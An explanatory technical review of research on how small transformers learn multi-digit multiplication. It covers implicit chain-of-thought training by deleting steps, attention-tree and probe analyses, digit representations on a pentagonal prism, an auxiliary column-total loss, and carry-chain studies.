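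Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs no teacher or emulator. One model first learns to write all the steps and the answer. Training then continues while the researchers delete the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the left. For 12 × 34, with digits written units first, the full steps are 84 + 063 (48 plus 360) and the answer is 804. The researchers remove the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until the model has to produce 804 directly from the problem.

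In symbols, let x be the problem, z₁ to z_m the step tokens and y the answer. At training step t, the model minimises

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x), with s = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

where T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the training examples) and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per epoch, which was 8 for multiplication. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left, and the objective is the same as in answer-only training. The two methods differ only in the weights with which the model arrives at that objective.

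The results for pretrained GPT-2 models, as exact-match accuracy, were as follows. A dash means that the papers give no result.

| Training | Model | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer only | GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 76% | 2% | – | – |
| ICoT by distillation | GPT-2 Small | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| ICoT by distillation | GPT-2 Medium | 96% | 96% | – | – |
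| ICoT by deleting steps | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, GPT-4 solved 44% of the five-digit problems and none of the nine-digit ones when it was given five worked examples and wrote out its steps.

In the distillation experiments, the 24-layer model solved five-digit problems and the 12-layer model mostly didn't, so Deng, Prasad and colleagues suggested that ICoT might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. The same 12-layer model later solved problems of up to nine digits with a different training method, which counts against that explanation, at least up to that length. A nine-digit problem has 246 step tokens, far more than twelve layers could work through one after another, so the network must do much of the work in parallel.

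*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for this. They used the same deletion method on simpler tasks, such as adding a number at each step and keeping only the remainder. With the same number of parameters, wide networks absorbed the steps more successfully than deep ones. If the networks were carrying out one written step per layer, extra depth should have helped more than extra width.

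The method has limits, and training is fragile. At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply without any written steps, though its accuracy stayed above 70% with some of them deleted. Training on seven-digit problems failed when 16 tokens were deleted per epoch instead of 8. It also failed when either of two precautions was left out: resetting the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights) after each deletion, and deleting a few extra tokens at random about 2% of the time. Even with both precautions, accuracy fell to zero at one point during training before recovering. In one pair of nine-digit runs that differed only in the random seed, one succeeded and the other didn't.

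Deleting steps from the right also worked much worse. Deng, Choi and Shieber suspect that the early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread their computation over all the positions of the problem. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model would have to fit the computation for those last steps into the few positions between the end of the steps and the answer.

### The training string for 8331 × 5015

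Bai and colleagues used the deletion method with the same format. For 8331 × 5015, the steps in ordinary notation are:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, running sum 124,965
- 8331 × 000 = 0, running sum 124,965
- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000

The final sum is the answer itself, 41,779,965. In the training data, every number appears units-first and padded with zeros to a fixed length, and the running sums stand in brackets. The problem is 1338*5105 and the answer 56997714 throughout. Between them, the steps shrink by eight tokens at a time:

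| Step tokens deleted | Steps that remain in the training example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55614+013380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 8 | 3380(569421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 16 | 421)+0000000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 24 | 0000(5694210)+00055614 |
| 32 | 4210)+00055614 |
| 40 | 055614 |
| 48 | none |

(The paper prints the first and last rows one digit short, as 5614 and 0005561. The version here follows the format that Deng, Prasad and colleagues describe, and its length matches the 46 step tokens that Deng, Choi and Shieber count for a four-digit problem.)

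Gradual deletion can teach something that answer-only training doesn't, because each deletion in the table adds only a little to what the model must do internally. After the first deletion, the model no longer writes the row 41,655, but it still has to write the running sum 124,965, which includes that row. It therefore has to work out the row's contribution internally, and it is trained to do so on a number only one addition away. By the time the running sums are deleted too, the model has practiced producing them without the rows.

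### A network small enough to take apart

Bai and colleagues trained a network from scratch because GPT-2 Small is hard to study, with twelve layers and prior training on a great deal of text. Their network has two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest design they found that worked with ICoT. They chose four-digit problems because these were the simplest on which answer-only training failed and ICoT succeeded.

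The implicit chain-of-thought model was trained on 80,800 examples, with eight more step tokens deleted each epoch. If the first epoch uses the full steps, no step tokens remain from the seventh epoch on. Training converged after 13 epochs, and the model then solved all 1,000 held-out problems correctly. The answer-only model, which had the same design and was trained on the same problems, reached only about 1% accuracy.

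The training set covered about 0.1% of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so memorising examples can't explain the result. The network could still make occasional errors despite its perfect score on 1,000 problems. A network that failed on 0.3% of problems would have about a 5% chance of passing the same test.

The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems. In experiments with counters and similar tasks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on inputs drawn differently from the training inputs fell as training removed more of the written steps. They think the networks may be learning shortcuts that generalise less well than the written procedure. This may not happen in multiplication, but a random sample contains few of the problems where a shortcut would be most likely to fail, such as those with long chains of carries.

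### Changing one digit of the problem

Bai and colleagues first tested which factor digits affect which answer digits in the trained network. They replaced one digit of a problem with a random one and measured how much this changed the network's score for each answer digit c_k. They used 1,000 samples for every pair of factor digit and answer digit.

In a correct network, a digit a_i or b_i can't affect any answer digit to the right of column i, because all its partial products belong in column i or further left. Partial products in column k should generally have the greatest effect on c_k.

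The network trained with implicit chain of thought (ICoT) showed the correct dependencies between the digits of the factors and the digits of the answer. The network trained only on answers lacked the dependencies that link early digits of the factors to the middle digits of the answer.

This result adds little to what we know from the successful network's accuracy score, because a network that gets every product right has to change its answer whenever a new digit changes the product, whatever method it uses. The experiment is more informative about the network that fails. It establishes cause and effect between the problem and the answer, but doesn't examine the computation in between.

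### Reading the column total

Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the column total ĉ_k (column sum plus carry-in) for each column from 2 to 6. The probe's input was the internal state at the position where the network predicts c_k, taken from the second layer after its attention heads but before its MLP layer. The probe's average error was much smaller for the ICoT network than for the answer-only one.

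The network has therefore gathered most of what it needs for the middle digits by this point. Whether it has also worked out the carry is harder to tell. In column 2 of 8331 × 5015, the partial products add up to 18, those in column 1 to 16, and column 0 holds 5. Weighting the lower columns by a tenth and a hundredth gives

18 + 1.6 + 0.05 = 19.65

while the true column total is 19. The two differ only by the rounding, and the difference is always less than 1. A probe whose typical error is around half a unit couldn't distinguish a network that has computed the carry from one that has merely added up the partial products with shrinking weights and has yet to round. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examines directly how small multiplication networks represent the carry.

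As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the network's next step, here the MLP layer, uses the column total.

### How the network gathers the partial products

The attention heads give the clearest picture of how the model multiplies. Bai and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 1,000 held-out problems to see where each head attends. They found a two-stage arrangement, which they call an attention tree. In the first layer, once the text includes digits of both factors, each head attends to only one pair of digits, one from each factor. The position where this happens then stores that pair. In the second layer, the heads at the position that predicts the next answer digit read from the positions storing the pairs needed for that digit.

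The paper works through the answer digit c₂, the hundreds digit. Its column sum needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and its carry-in needs a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀ from the lower columns. With the digits of 8331 × 5015 filled in, the first layer stores these pairs:

| Position in the text | Digits the first layer gathers there | Partial product | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁ (head 1) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
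| b₂ | a₀ and b₂ (head 2) | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| b₃ | a₀ and b₁ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀ (head 1) | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 |
| c₀ | a₀ and b₁ (head 2) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The network predicts c₂ from the position of c₁, the last digit it has written. From there, two second-layer heads read six positions in two groups, one containing b₀, b₂ and c₁ and the other containing b₃, a separator mark and c₀. Together, these positions hold all three pairs for column 2 and both pairs for column 1.

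Most of the storing happens before the network produces any of the answer. By position b₂, it has processed all of the first factor and three digits of the second, so it can already gather the digit pairs for a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. Two layers can be enough because the first handles the partial products in parallel at different positions, and the second only has to combine them. Bai and colleagues say that similar trees for all eight answer digits can be reconstructed from the attention maps.

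The tree for c₂ is missing a₀b₀, the product of the two units digits, which no store in the table holds. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may reuse information about a₀ and b₀ that it fetched for other pairs, or that one second-layer head attends slightly to a₀. They consider this product minor for c₂ compared with the others. Its average effect is small, but it changes c₂ in about 16% of random problems, because the carry from column 0 pushes column 1 past a multiple of ten. A network that gets every problem right must account for a₀b₀, so the tree as described is not a complete method for computing c₂.

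The tree is a map of attention weights, averaged over many problems. It shows that the right digits come together at certain positions and that later heads read from those positions, but not that the network forms the partial products there or that c₂ depends on them.

Activation patching could test this by copying the first-layer state at position b₂ from a run on 8341 × 5015 into a run on 8331 × 5015. If the tree is right, only a₁b₁ changes, from 3 to 4. The column total for c₂ then rises from 19 to 20, and the network should write 0. The correct digit is 9 for 8331 × 5015 and 1 for 8341 × 5015, so a 0 would be hard to explain any other way. The paper reports no experiment of this kind, and it fairly describes the network as "partially" reverse-engineered.

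### From a pair of digits to their product

Gathering 3 and 5 in one place is not the same as computing 15. What an attention head actually produces is a blend. Suppose a first-layer head puts a share α of its attention on the digit a_i and the rest on b_j. Its output is then

αA_i + (1−α)B_j + ε

Here A_i = W_O W_V E[a_i] is the vector the head makes from the digit a_i. E[a_i] is the digit's embedding, the vector the network starts from for that token, and W_V and W_O are the head's weight matrices. B_j is defined the same way for b_j. The small remainder ε accounts for attention to other tokens. The formula leaves out the part of each state that encodes position.

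Each digit has ten possible values, so the head has a hundred possible outputs. These outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all points made by adding a point from one set to a point from another. If α is 0.8, the outputs fall into ten clusters, one for each value of a_i. Inside each cluster, the ten points for the values of b_j repeat the arrangement of the clusters at a quarter of the size.

Bai and colleagues saw such nested clusters when they plotted the outputs along the three directions in which they vary most. They explain the matching shapes with the covariance, which describes how a cloud of points spreads in each direction:

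Σ_ATT = α²Σ_A + (1−α)²Σ_B

Fixing a_i leaves only (1−α)²Σ_B. The same matrices and digit embeddings produce both Σ_A and Σ_B, so the small clusters spread in the same directions as the large arrangement.

This geometry follows almost automatically from the attention pattern, although the paper's abstract presents it as a representation that the failing network lacks. Any head that divides its attention between two digits in steady proportions will produce a Minkowski sum, whether or not the network then multiplies them. The plots do confirm that the proportions are steady across problems, which an averaged attention map can't show.

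The blend can identify the pair of digits if the digit vectors have enough dimensions. If each digit were represented only by its value, a head with α = 0.6 would output 3.8 for the digits 3 and 5 and also for 1 and 8, even though the products are 15 and 8.

Once the network has identified the pair of digits, it still has to multiply them. In the blend, replacing a 3 with a 4 adds the same vector, α(A₄ − A₃), whatever the other digit is. In a product, the same replacement adds the other digit, so 3 × 5 grows by 5 but 3 × 1 grows by 1. No weighted sum of the blend's components can behave like that, so the network needs a nonlinear step, one whose output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs. Bai and colleagues don't trace where that step occurs.

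A much simpler case shows that one such step can be enough. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, analysed ICoT for the task of multiplying together a hidden selection of inputs that are each +1 or −1. An attention head that attends equally to two of these inputs outputs their average, (a+b)/2. This is 1 or −1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. The next component applies a fixed function φ with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1, which gives

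φ((a+b)/2) = ab

so an average becomes a product in one step. Stacking such layers multiplies the inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, much like a tournament. Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns to do this when training removes the written steps one level of the tree at a time.

The function φ is built into the network, though, so the proof covers learning where to attend but not learning to multiply. The corresponding function for decimal digits is also far more complicated, because it has to give the right result for 55 different pairs of digits, while φ handles only three possible averages.

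In the multiplication network, the MLP layers are the obvious candidates for this step, and the first layer's MLP most likely forms the partial products. It acts at each position right after the heads have brought a pair of digits there. The probe read the column total in the second layer before that layer's MLP had acted, when the layer had only combined states from different positions. If the column total is already available there as a weighted sum, the partial products should already exist.

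However, this inference depends on the probe's accuracy. For two random digits, the formula 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25 never multiplies the digits together, yet it accounts for 83% of the variance in their product. A probe can therefore get fairly close to the column total from blended digits alone, and only a very small error would show that the products are there. A better test would be to compare the probe's error before and after the first MLP layer, or to fit a second probe to the digits themselves and measure how much worse it does.

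### Digits on a pentagonal prism

The network also represents digits in an orderly way, which Bai and colleagues describe with a Fourier basis, a set of waves that repeat at different rates as the digit n goes from 0 to 9. They took the rates k = 0, 1, 2 and 5 from Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 study of how language models add. These give six functions:

Φ(n) = [1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ]

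The first function is constant (k = 0). The next two place the ten digits around a circle (k = 1). The two after that double the angle between consecutive digits (k = 2), so digits that differ by 5 land on the same point. The last function is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones (k = 5).

Bai and colleagues plotted the final internal states at the prediction slot for c₂, again along the three directions of greatest variation, and found the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The strongest direction separates the even digits, on one pentagonal face, from the odd digits, on the other. The other two directions correspond to the k = 2 functions and place each digit around its pentagon according to its remainder after division by 5.

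| Remainder on division by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner on the even face | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Corner on the odd face | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The digits in each column of the table sit directly opposite each other on the prism.

This code is convenient for the last step of the calculation. The answer digit is the last digit of the column total, which depends only on whether the total is even or odd and on its remainder when divided by 5. A column total of 49 is odd and leaves a remainder of 4, so the digit is 9. The network could work out these two properties separately, without needing to handle the tens.

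The code also fits the suggestion by Baeumel and colleagues that heuristic neurons may be parts of larger digit circuits. In a network that uses this code, a neuron that responds to odd column totals would be part of an exact procedure. (Nobody has shown that pretrained models use such neurons this way when they multiply.)

To measure how well the code describes the network, Bai and colleagues fitted the six functions to three parts of it. Each fit takes a list of ten numbers, one for each digit, and finds the combination of the six functions that comes closest. R² is the share of the variation in the list that the combination accounts for. The median values were:

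| Part of the network | Median R² with k = 0, 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 0.84 |
| Output weights of the last MLP layer | 0.95 |
| Final internal states | 0.99 |

Fitting the same six functions to lists of ten random numbers would give an average R² of about 5/9, or 0.56, because five of the functions aren't constant and ten numbers have nine degrees of freedom once their average is set aside. The embeddings' R² of 0.84 is therefore good but less striking than it sounds, while 0.95 and 0.99 are well beyond chance.

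The three results aren't fully independent, either. To get ten numbers from the MLP weights and the final states, the researchers compared them with the ten digit embeddings, so any wave pattern in the embeddings partly carries over. The paper also reports a perfect fit after adding the waves for k = 3 and 4, which is uninformative because the basis then has ten independent functions, enough to fit any ten numbers exactly.

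Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the corresponding plot for the answer-only network, and they count the prism among the efficient representations this network lacks. But the plot is for c₂, a digit the answer-only network did eventually learn, so a network can evidently get that digit right without a visible prism.

The network certainly uses its final internal state, because the scores for the next digit come directly from it, while there is some doubt about whether it uses the column total. But the prism in the final state represents a digit that the network has already computed. The step that turns a column total of 49 into a 9 happens earlier, in the second layer's MLP, which the paper examines only through the pattern in its output weights.

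## The view that answer-only training never finds the long-range dependencies

The answer-only network has the same architecture as the network trained with implicit chain of thought (ICoT) and was trained on the same problems, but it solves only about 1% of four-digit multiplications. Bai and colleagues conclude that the architecture can represent the solution but that training on answers alone doesn't lead to it. In their account, the answer-only network settles in a local optimum that lacks the long-range dependencies needed to compute the middle digits.

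Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. For answer-only training, the loss on one problem is

L_LM = −Σ log P(c_k | a, b, c₀, …, c_{k−1})

A digit that the network predicts correctly with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and an even guess among the ten digits adds about 2.3. Gradient descent calculates the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A local optimum is a set of weights from which every small move raises the loss, even though a very different set would give a much lower one.

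A much better set of weights exists, because the ICoT network has one, and that network finishes its training on this same loss. The dispute is about whether training on answers alone can find such a set.

### How badly the network fails

The answer-only network stopped improving after 13 epochs, even when trained for 60. It solved only about 1% of the problems it had trained on, so it wasn't overfitting, which means doing well on training problems but badly on new ones. A larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better, getting 1% of products and 80% of digits correct.

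A network can get 81% of digits right but only 1% of products, because a product is exact only when all eight digits are right. The rates for single digits below are illustrative, not measured. An accuracy of 81% means about 6.5 correct digits out of eight. If the four digits that the network learns (c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₇) are always right, the other four contribute about 2.5, an average of 62% each. If each of those four were right 62% of the time, independently of the rest, 15% of the products would be exact. Unequal rates with the same average make exact products rarer. For example, rates of 100%, 100%, 38% and 10% would give only 4%.

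Independent errors can't bring accuracy below that, since guessing alone gets a digit right 10% of the time. To reach 1%, the errors in different digits would have to fall mostly on different problems, so that few answers are entirely correct. Alternatively, the 81% may include some symbols that are easier to predict than the digits. Either way, the network does better than guessing on the middle digits. The paper describes these digits as never learned in the sense that their loss never came close to zero.

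### What is missing inside

Bai and colleagues found that, in the answer-only network, early factor digits did not influence the middle digits of the answer, a linear probe could not read a column total accurately, and the prism-shaped arrangement of digits was absent.

These tests measure a network that has already failed, so they can't easily show why it failed. Any network that gets the middle digits wrong must be missing some dependency between the factors and those digits, whether the cause is a local optimum, too few examples or an awkward way of writing the problem. The case for a local optimum depends on how the network learns over time and on what happens when the training changes.

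### The order in which the digits are learned

Bai and colleagues recorded the loss for each answer digit separately during training, along with its gradient norm, which measures how sensitive that digit's loss is to small changes in the weights. The losses for c₀ and c₁ fell almost to zero within the first few steps, followed by the loss for c₇. Each digit's gradient vanished along with its loss. The network learned c₂ some time later.

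From then on, only c₃ to c₆, the digits the network had not yet learned, still produced sizeable gradients, but their losses levelled off anyway. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern. The failure therefore can't be due to gradients from the easy digits outweighing those from the hard ones, at least later in training.

It is less certain whether this is a local optimum in the strict sense. At a local optimum, the gradient averaged over all the training problems is zero. But training uses small batches of problems that pull the weights in different directions, so the gradient norm can stay well above zero even there. The curves are therefore consistent with either a local optimum or a plateau, where the loss still slopes downwards but so gently that training seems to have stopped.

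The distinction matters in practice because longer training could eventually move a network off a plateau. Sixty epochs of 80,800 problems are about 4.8 million training examples, which is a lot for a two-layer network but not for a language model. One could settle the matter by examining how the loss changes in many directions around the final weights. Bai and colleagues infer the local optimum because the curves level off and the larger network shows no improvement.

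Early in training, the network learns the product digits that depend mostly on a few digits of the factors. These include c₇, although in principle it depends on every partial product.

### Adding the column total to the training

If the network fails because nothing leads it to the long-range dependencies, a training signal that requires them should help. Bai and colleagues tested this with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimises alongside the main loss. This term trains the network to predict the column total ĉ_k, which they had earlier probed for.

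They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At the prediction slot for c_k, each predictor takes the output of its head, o_{h,k}, and computes a weighted sum of its components:

- predicted column total: z_{h,k} = w_h · o_{h,k}
- auxiliary loss: L_aux = ½ Σ_h ⅛ Σ_k (z_{h,k} − ĉ_k)²
- combined loss: L = L_LM + λ L_aux

The sums run over the two heads and the eight answer digits, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. For 8331 × 5015, the targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. In column 3, where the target is 49, predicting 44 gives a squared error of 25 and predicting 48 gives a squared error of 1.

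Each predictor works like a linear probe, except that training it also changes the network. The gradient of the auxiliary loss passes through the predictor into the attention head and on to the first layer, altering how the network gathers and combines the digits. The predictors' outputs don't feed into the answer, so the network can multiply without them after training.

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy on four-digit problems without seeing any written steps. It again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. This order, inwards from both ends of the answer, is plausible for a network learning to carry, since each column's total includes a carry from the column below.

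The network forms an attention tree much like the ICoT network's, except that one second-layer head, at the prediction slot for c_k, attends to all the digits of both factors up to position k at once. For c₃, that means all eight digits.

The auxiliary loss may have produced this head directly. A weighted sum of digits can estimate a column total fairly well without multiplying anything, so a head that blends all the digits would be an easy way to lower the auxiliary loss, with the stored pairs supplying the rest. Bai and colleagues report the attention pattern but don't test what the head contributes. They say the mechanism is similar, but not necessarily identical, to the ICoT network's.

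With the auxiliary loss, a network with the same architecture learns to store and retrieve digit pairs, so the failing network lacked a training signal that led it to do so. This counts against the explanation from the UChicago Data Science Institute, whose researchers took part in the study. The institute describes the failing network as trapped because its architecture doesn't let it store and retrieve intermediate results.

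### What the extra signal supplies

The success of the auxiliary loss shows that giving the network the column total as a target is enough for it to learn, but not that the network originally failed only because it lacked that target. If a change that supplies no intermediate values also made the network succeed, the missing target couldn't be the whole explanation.

The auxiliary loss makes the network attend to distant digits and provides the carry, which the answer digits leave out. It also rewards partial progress, which is perhaps its most important benefit.

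Suppose a network has the correct carry-in for column 3 but only some of the column's four partial products. The following figures, calculated for random digits, compare the accuracy of the network's best possible guess at the answer digit with how much of the variation in the column sum the network can account for.

| Partial products available | Best guess at c₃ is right | Variation in column sum accounted for |
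|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10.7% | 0% |
| 1 of 4 | 11.6% | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 27.0% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

Learning to use the first partial product barely improves a network's prediction of the answer digit, because the missing products can still shift that digit to any value. The answer-only loss therefore barely falls until the network uses nearly all the partial products. The squared error on the column total, however, falls by the same amount with each product the network learns to use, so gradient descent can add them one at a time.

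On this view, learning is difficult because the network must combine many pieces before it gains much benefit, and this would be true even if all the digits were side by side. Bai and colleagues could still be right that answer-only training fails to find the dependencies, but "long-range" would be a poor description of why. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities because the column total supplies the distant digits, the carry and the partial credit at once. Training with the column sum s_k as the target would be a useful comparison because it keeps the partial credit but leaves out the carry.

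Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is specific to multiplication. It requires someone to know the algorithm and calculate the column totals in advance. They present the auxiliary loss as an example of a helpful inductive bias (anything that makes a network more likely to learn one kind of solution than another) and hope that more general ones exist.

### Larger models that learn from answers

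The claim that answer-only training *never* finds the dependencies also has to be consistent with results from larger models. Bai and colleagues write that scaling doesn't help, and cite a 2-billion-parameter model that, after fine-tuning, "still plateaus at 95% accuracy". The model comes from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), where the results look rather different.

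The model belongs to a family called MathGLM. Yang and colleagues trained the arithmetic models from scratch on about 50 million records, and fine-tuned other models for word problems. The arithmetic records mix addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and include decimals, fractions and negative numbers. Training began with numbers of up to five digits, and a further 50,000 records then introduced numbers of up to twelve digits.

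Each step in the paper's "step-by-step" training data is a whole operation, not a line of long multiplication. For example, 6 × 5 × 4 becomes 30 × 4 and then 120, and 792 × 509 becomes 403,128 in a single step within a longer expression. When asked for 1234 × 7809, the 2-billion-parameter model gives 9,636,306 without writing any partial products. Writing one operation at a time raised its accuracy on mixed expressions from 41% to 93%, but it still answered each multiplication within them directly.

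The 95% is the model's score on four-digit multiplication in BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Yang and colleagues report only this score from the end of training and give no learning curve for the task, so there is no evidence of a plateau. Their smaller models scored lower, which suggests that scale helped. On an overall arithmetic test, they found that accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data.

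Deng, Prasad and colleagues took the MathGLM results as evidence that sufficiently large models can reason internally over several steps. They also trained three sizes of GPT-2 on answers alone, with ten times as many four-digit problems as Bai and colleagues used in a later study. Two of them also worked on that later study. The table compares exact-match accuracy for all these models.

| Model | Layers | Starting point | Training data | Four digits | Five digits |
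|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai's small network | 2 | from scratch | 80,800 problems | about 1% | – |
| Bai's larger network | 12 | from scratch | as above | about 1% | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | pretrained | 808,000 problems per length | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | pretrained | as above | 76% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | pretrained | as above | 34% | 1% |
| MathGLM-10M | 15 | from scratch | 50 million mixed records | 80% | 42% |
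| MathGLM-100M | 35 | from scratch | as above | 80% | 56% |
| MathGLM-500M | 40 | from scratch | as above | 90% | 60% |
| MathGLM-2B | 40 | from scratch | as above | 95% | 90% |

The GPT-2 results only partly support the idea that size doesn't help. The 24-layer model did far better than the 12-layer one on four-digit problems, but the 36-layer model fell back to 34%, and all three failed with five digits. Each figure is a single reported result, so an unlucky run or unsuitable training settings could explain the drop as well as size could.

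MathGLM's results are harder to reconcile with a general claim of failure. It gets 95% of four-digit products right, which requires correct middle digits, and those depend on nearly all the digits of the factors. It writes the leading digit first, so it can't build up the answer from the units. Memorisation doesn't explain the results, at least for five digits. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and 50 million training records with at most ten steps each could contain only about 6% of them.

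The most informative comparison is between Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network and MathGLM-10M, which has 15 layers and 10 million parameters. Both were trained from scratch on data that showed no intermediate steps within a multiplication, but Bai and colleagues' network solved about 1% of four-digit problems, while MathGLM-10M solved 80%. The networks differ in several ways, including their number of attention heads and the order in which they write digits. By far the largest difference is that MathGLM had about 600 times as many training records.

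The mix of problems may have mattered as well as the number. MathGLM's training records include many short products, whose middle digits depend on only two or three partial products, so the model could learn to combine a few partial products before it had to combine many. This progression would give it some of the partial credit that the auxiliary loss provides, even with only correct answers as targets. Bai and colleagues trained their network only on four-digit problems, so their result is best understood as a failure of answer-only training under those conditions.

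## The view that carries need a place to be held

A network needs the carry from column 3 to get column 4 of a product right, but that carry doesn't appear in the answer. Some researchers think direct multiplication fails because the network has to work out several carries in succession and has too little room in its internal states to keep the intermediate results. If they are right, answer-only training should work once a network has enough room and suitable examples.

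### Multiplying by a single digit

Qiu and colleagues, who argued for this view in 2024, began with the easier task of multiplying a five-digit number by one digit. Each column then has a single partial product, and no carry is larger than 8. They divided the work in a column into subtasks:

- base multiply: find the product of the two digits
- carry: work out what the column to the right passes on
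- use carry: add that carry to the product
- use carry and further carry: add the carry and also pass a new one to the left

Researchers trained a one-layer network and tracked its loss separately for problems that need each subtask. The loss fell first for products that don't carry, then at about the same time for products that do carry and for the carry itself. The loss for using a carry stayed flat until the network could compute carries. The loss for the combined subtask fell last and was the noisiest. This order is consistent with the network building each subtask on the earlier ones, but the later subtasks also depend on more digits, which could delay them anyway.

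Qiu and colleagues give 47134 × 9 = 424,206 as an example of the chained carries on which the loss stayed high:

- 4 × 9 = 36: write 6, carry 3
- 3 × 9 + 3 = 30: write 0, carry 3
- 1 × 9 + 3 = 12: write 2, carry 1
- 7 × 9 + 1 = 64: write 4, carry 6
- 4 × 9 + 6 = 42: write 42

In the tens and hundreds columns, the incoming carry also increases the outgoing carry. Without the incoming carry, 27 would carry only 2 and 9 would carry nothing.

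### A staircase of attention heads

When a network with three attention heads writes the leading digit first, its heads attend to three adjacent digits of the five-digit number and shift one digit to the right for each answer digit, so a plot of their attention looks like a staircase. To write the digit in column 4, one head attends to the number's digit in column 4 for the base product. Another attends to column 3 for the carry, and the third attends to column 2, in case a carry from there increases the carry from column 3. The MLP layer then combines the three.

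The network therefore uses only three neighbouring digits of the factor for each answer digit. Qiu and colleagues argue that it fails on chained carries because these need at least four. In their example, 47134 × 9, three digits are enough to work out each answer digit, so it doesn't support their claim. A clearer case is 22222 × 9 = 199,998 and 22223 × 9 = 200,007, where changing the last digit of the factor changes every digit of the product. A network that uses only the first three digits can't determine whether the answer starts with 1 or 2.

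Writing the answer units-first helped at every number of heads. The table shows exact-match accuracy for a five-digit number times one digit.

| Attention heads | Leading digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 91.2% | 99.9% |

In the units-first network, one head attends mainly to answer digits that the network has already written. These digits can replace the missing part of the chain. In the tens column of 47134 × 9, for example, the partial product is 27 and the digit just written is 0. The carry-in is at most 8, so the column total must be 30 and the outgoing carry is 3. This calculation doesn't require any digits further to the right.

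This shortcut is weaker when both factors are long, because the carry-in can then exceed 9. A column sum of 48 and an answer digit of 9 could mean a total of 49, 59 or 69, so the network also needs a rough estimate of the carry-in.

To check what each head does, Qiu and colleagues disabled the heads one at a time. In the 2024 paper, they report that disabling the base-multiply head damaged performance on that subtask, while disabling the others had little effect on it. They report similar results for the other subtasks. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced each head's output in a units-first network with its average over the whole dataset and reported the resulting loss on problems for each subtask.

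| Head disabled | Base multiply | Carry | Use carry and further carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss without the key head is higher, so the network is assigning high probability to wrong digits. The paper calls the other effects minor, but a loss of 1.258 means the correct digit gets a probability of about 28%, so the heads specialise only partly.

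The researchers chose three heads because that number separates the subtasks most clearly. With fewer heads, one head takes on several subtasks, and with more, several heads do the same one. The staircase is not specific to a single training run. Networks trained with other random seeds or optimizers behaved similarly, and the attention maps of networks trained on ten-digit and fifteen-digit numbers showed the same subtasks.

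### What changes when both numbers are long

The one-layer network got no products right when both factors had five digits, whether it wrote the answer's digits in forward or reverse order. To find out where it starts to fail, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fixed some digits of the second factor at zero. Each remaining digit produces one row of the long multiplication, and rows can overlap.

| Digits of the second factor that vary | Columns where rows overlap | Leading digit first | Units first |
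|---|---|---|---|
| Units | none | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| Units and ten-thousands | 4 and 5 | 16.8% | 22.0% |
| Units and tens | 1 to 5 | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Units, tens and hundreds | 1 to 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

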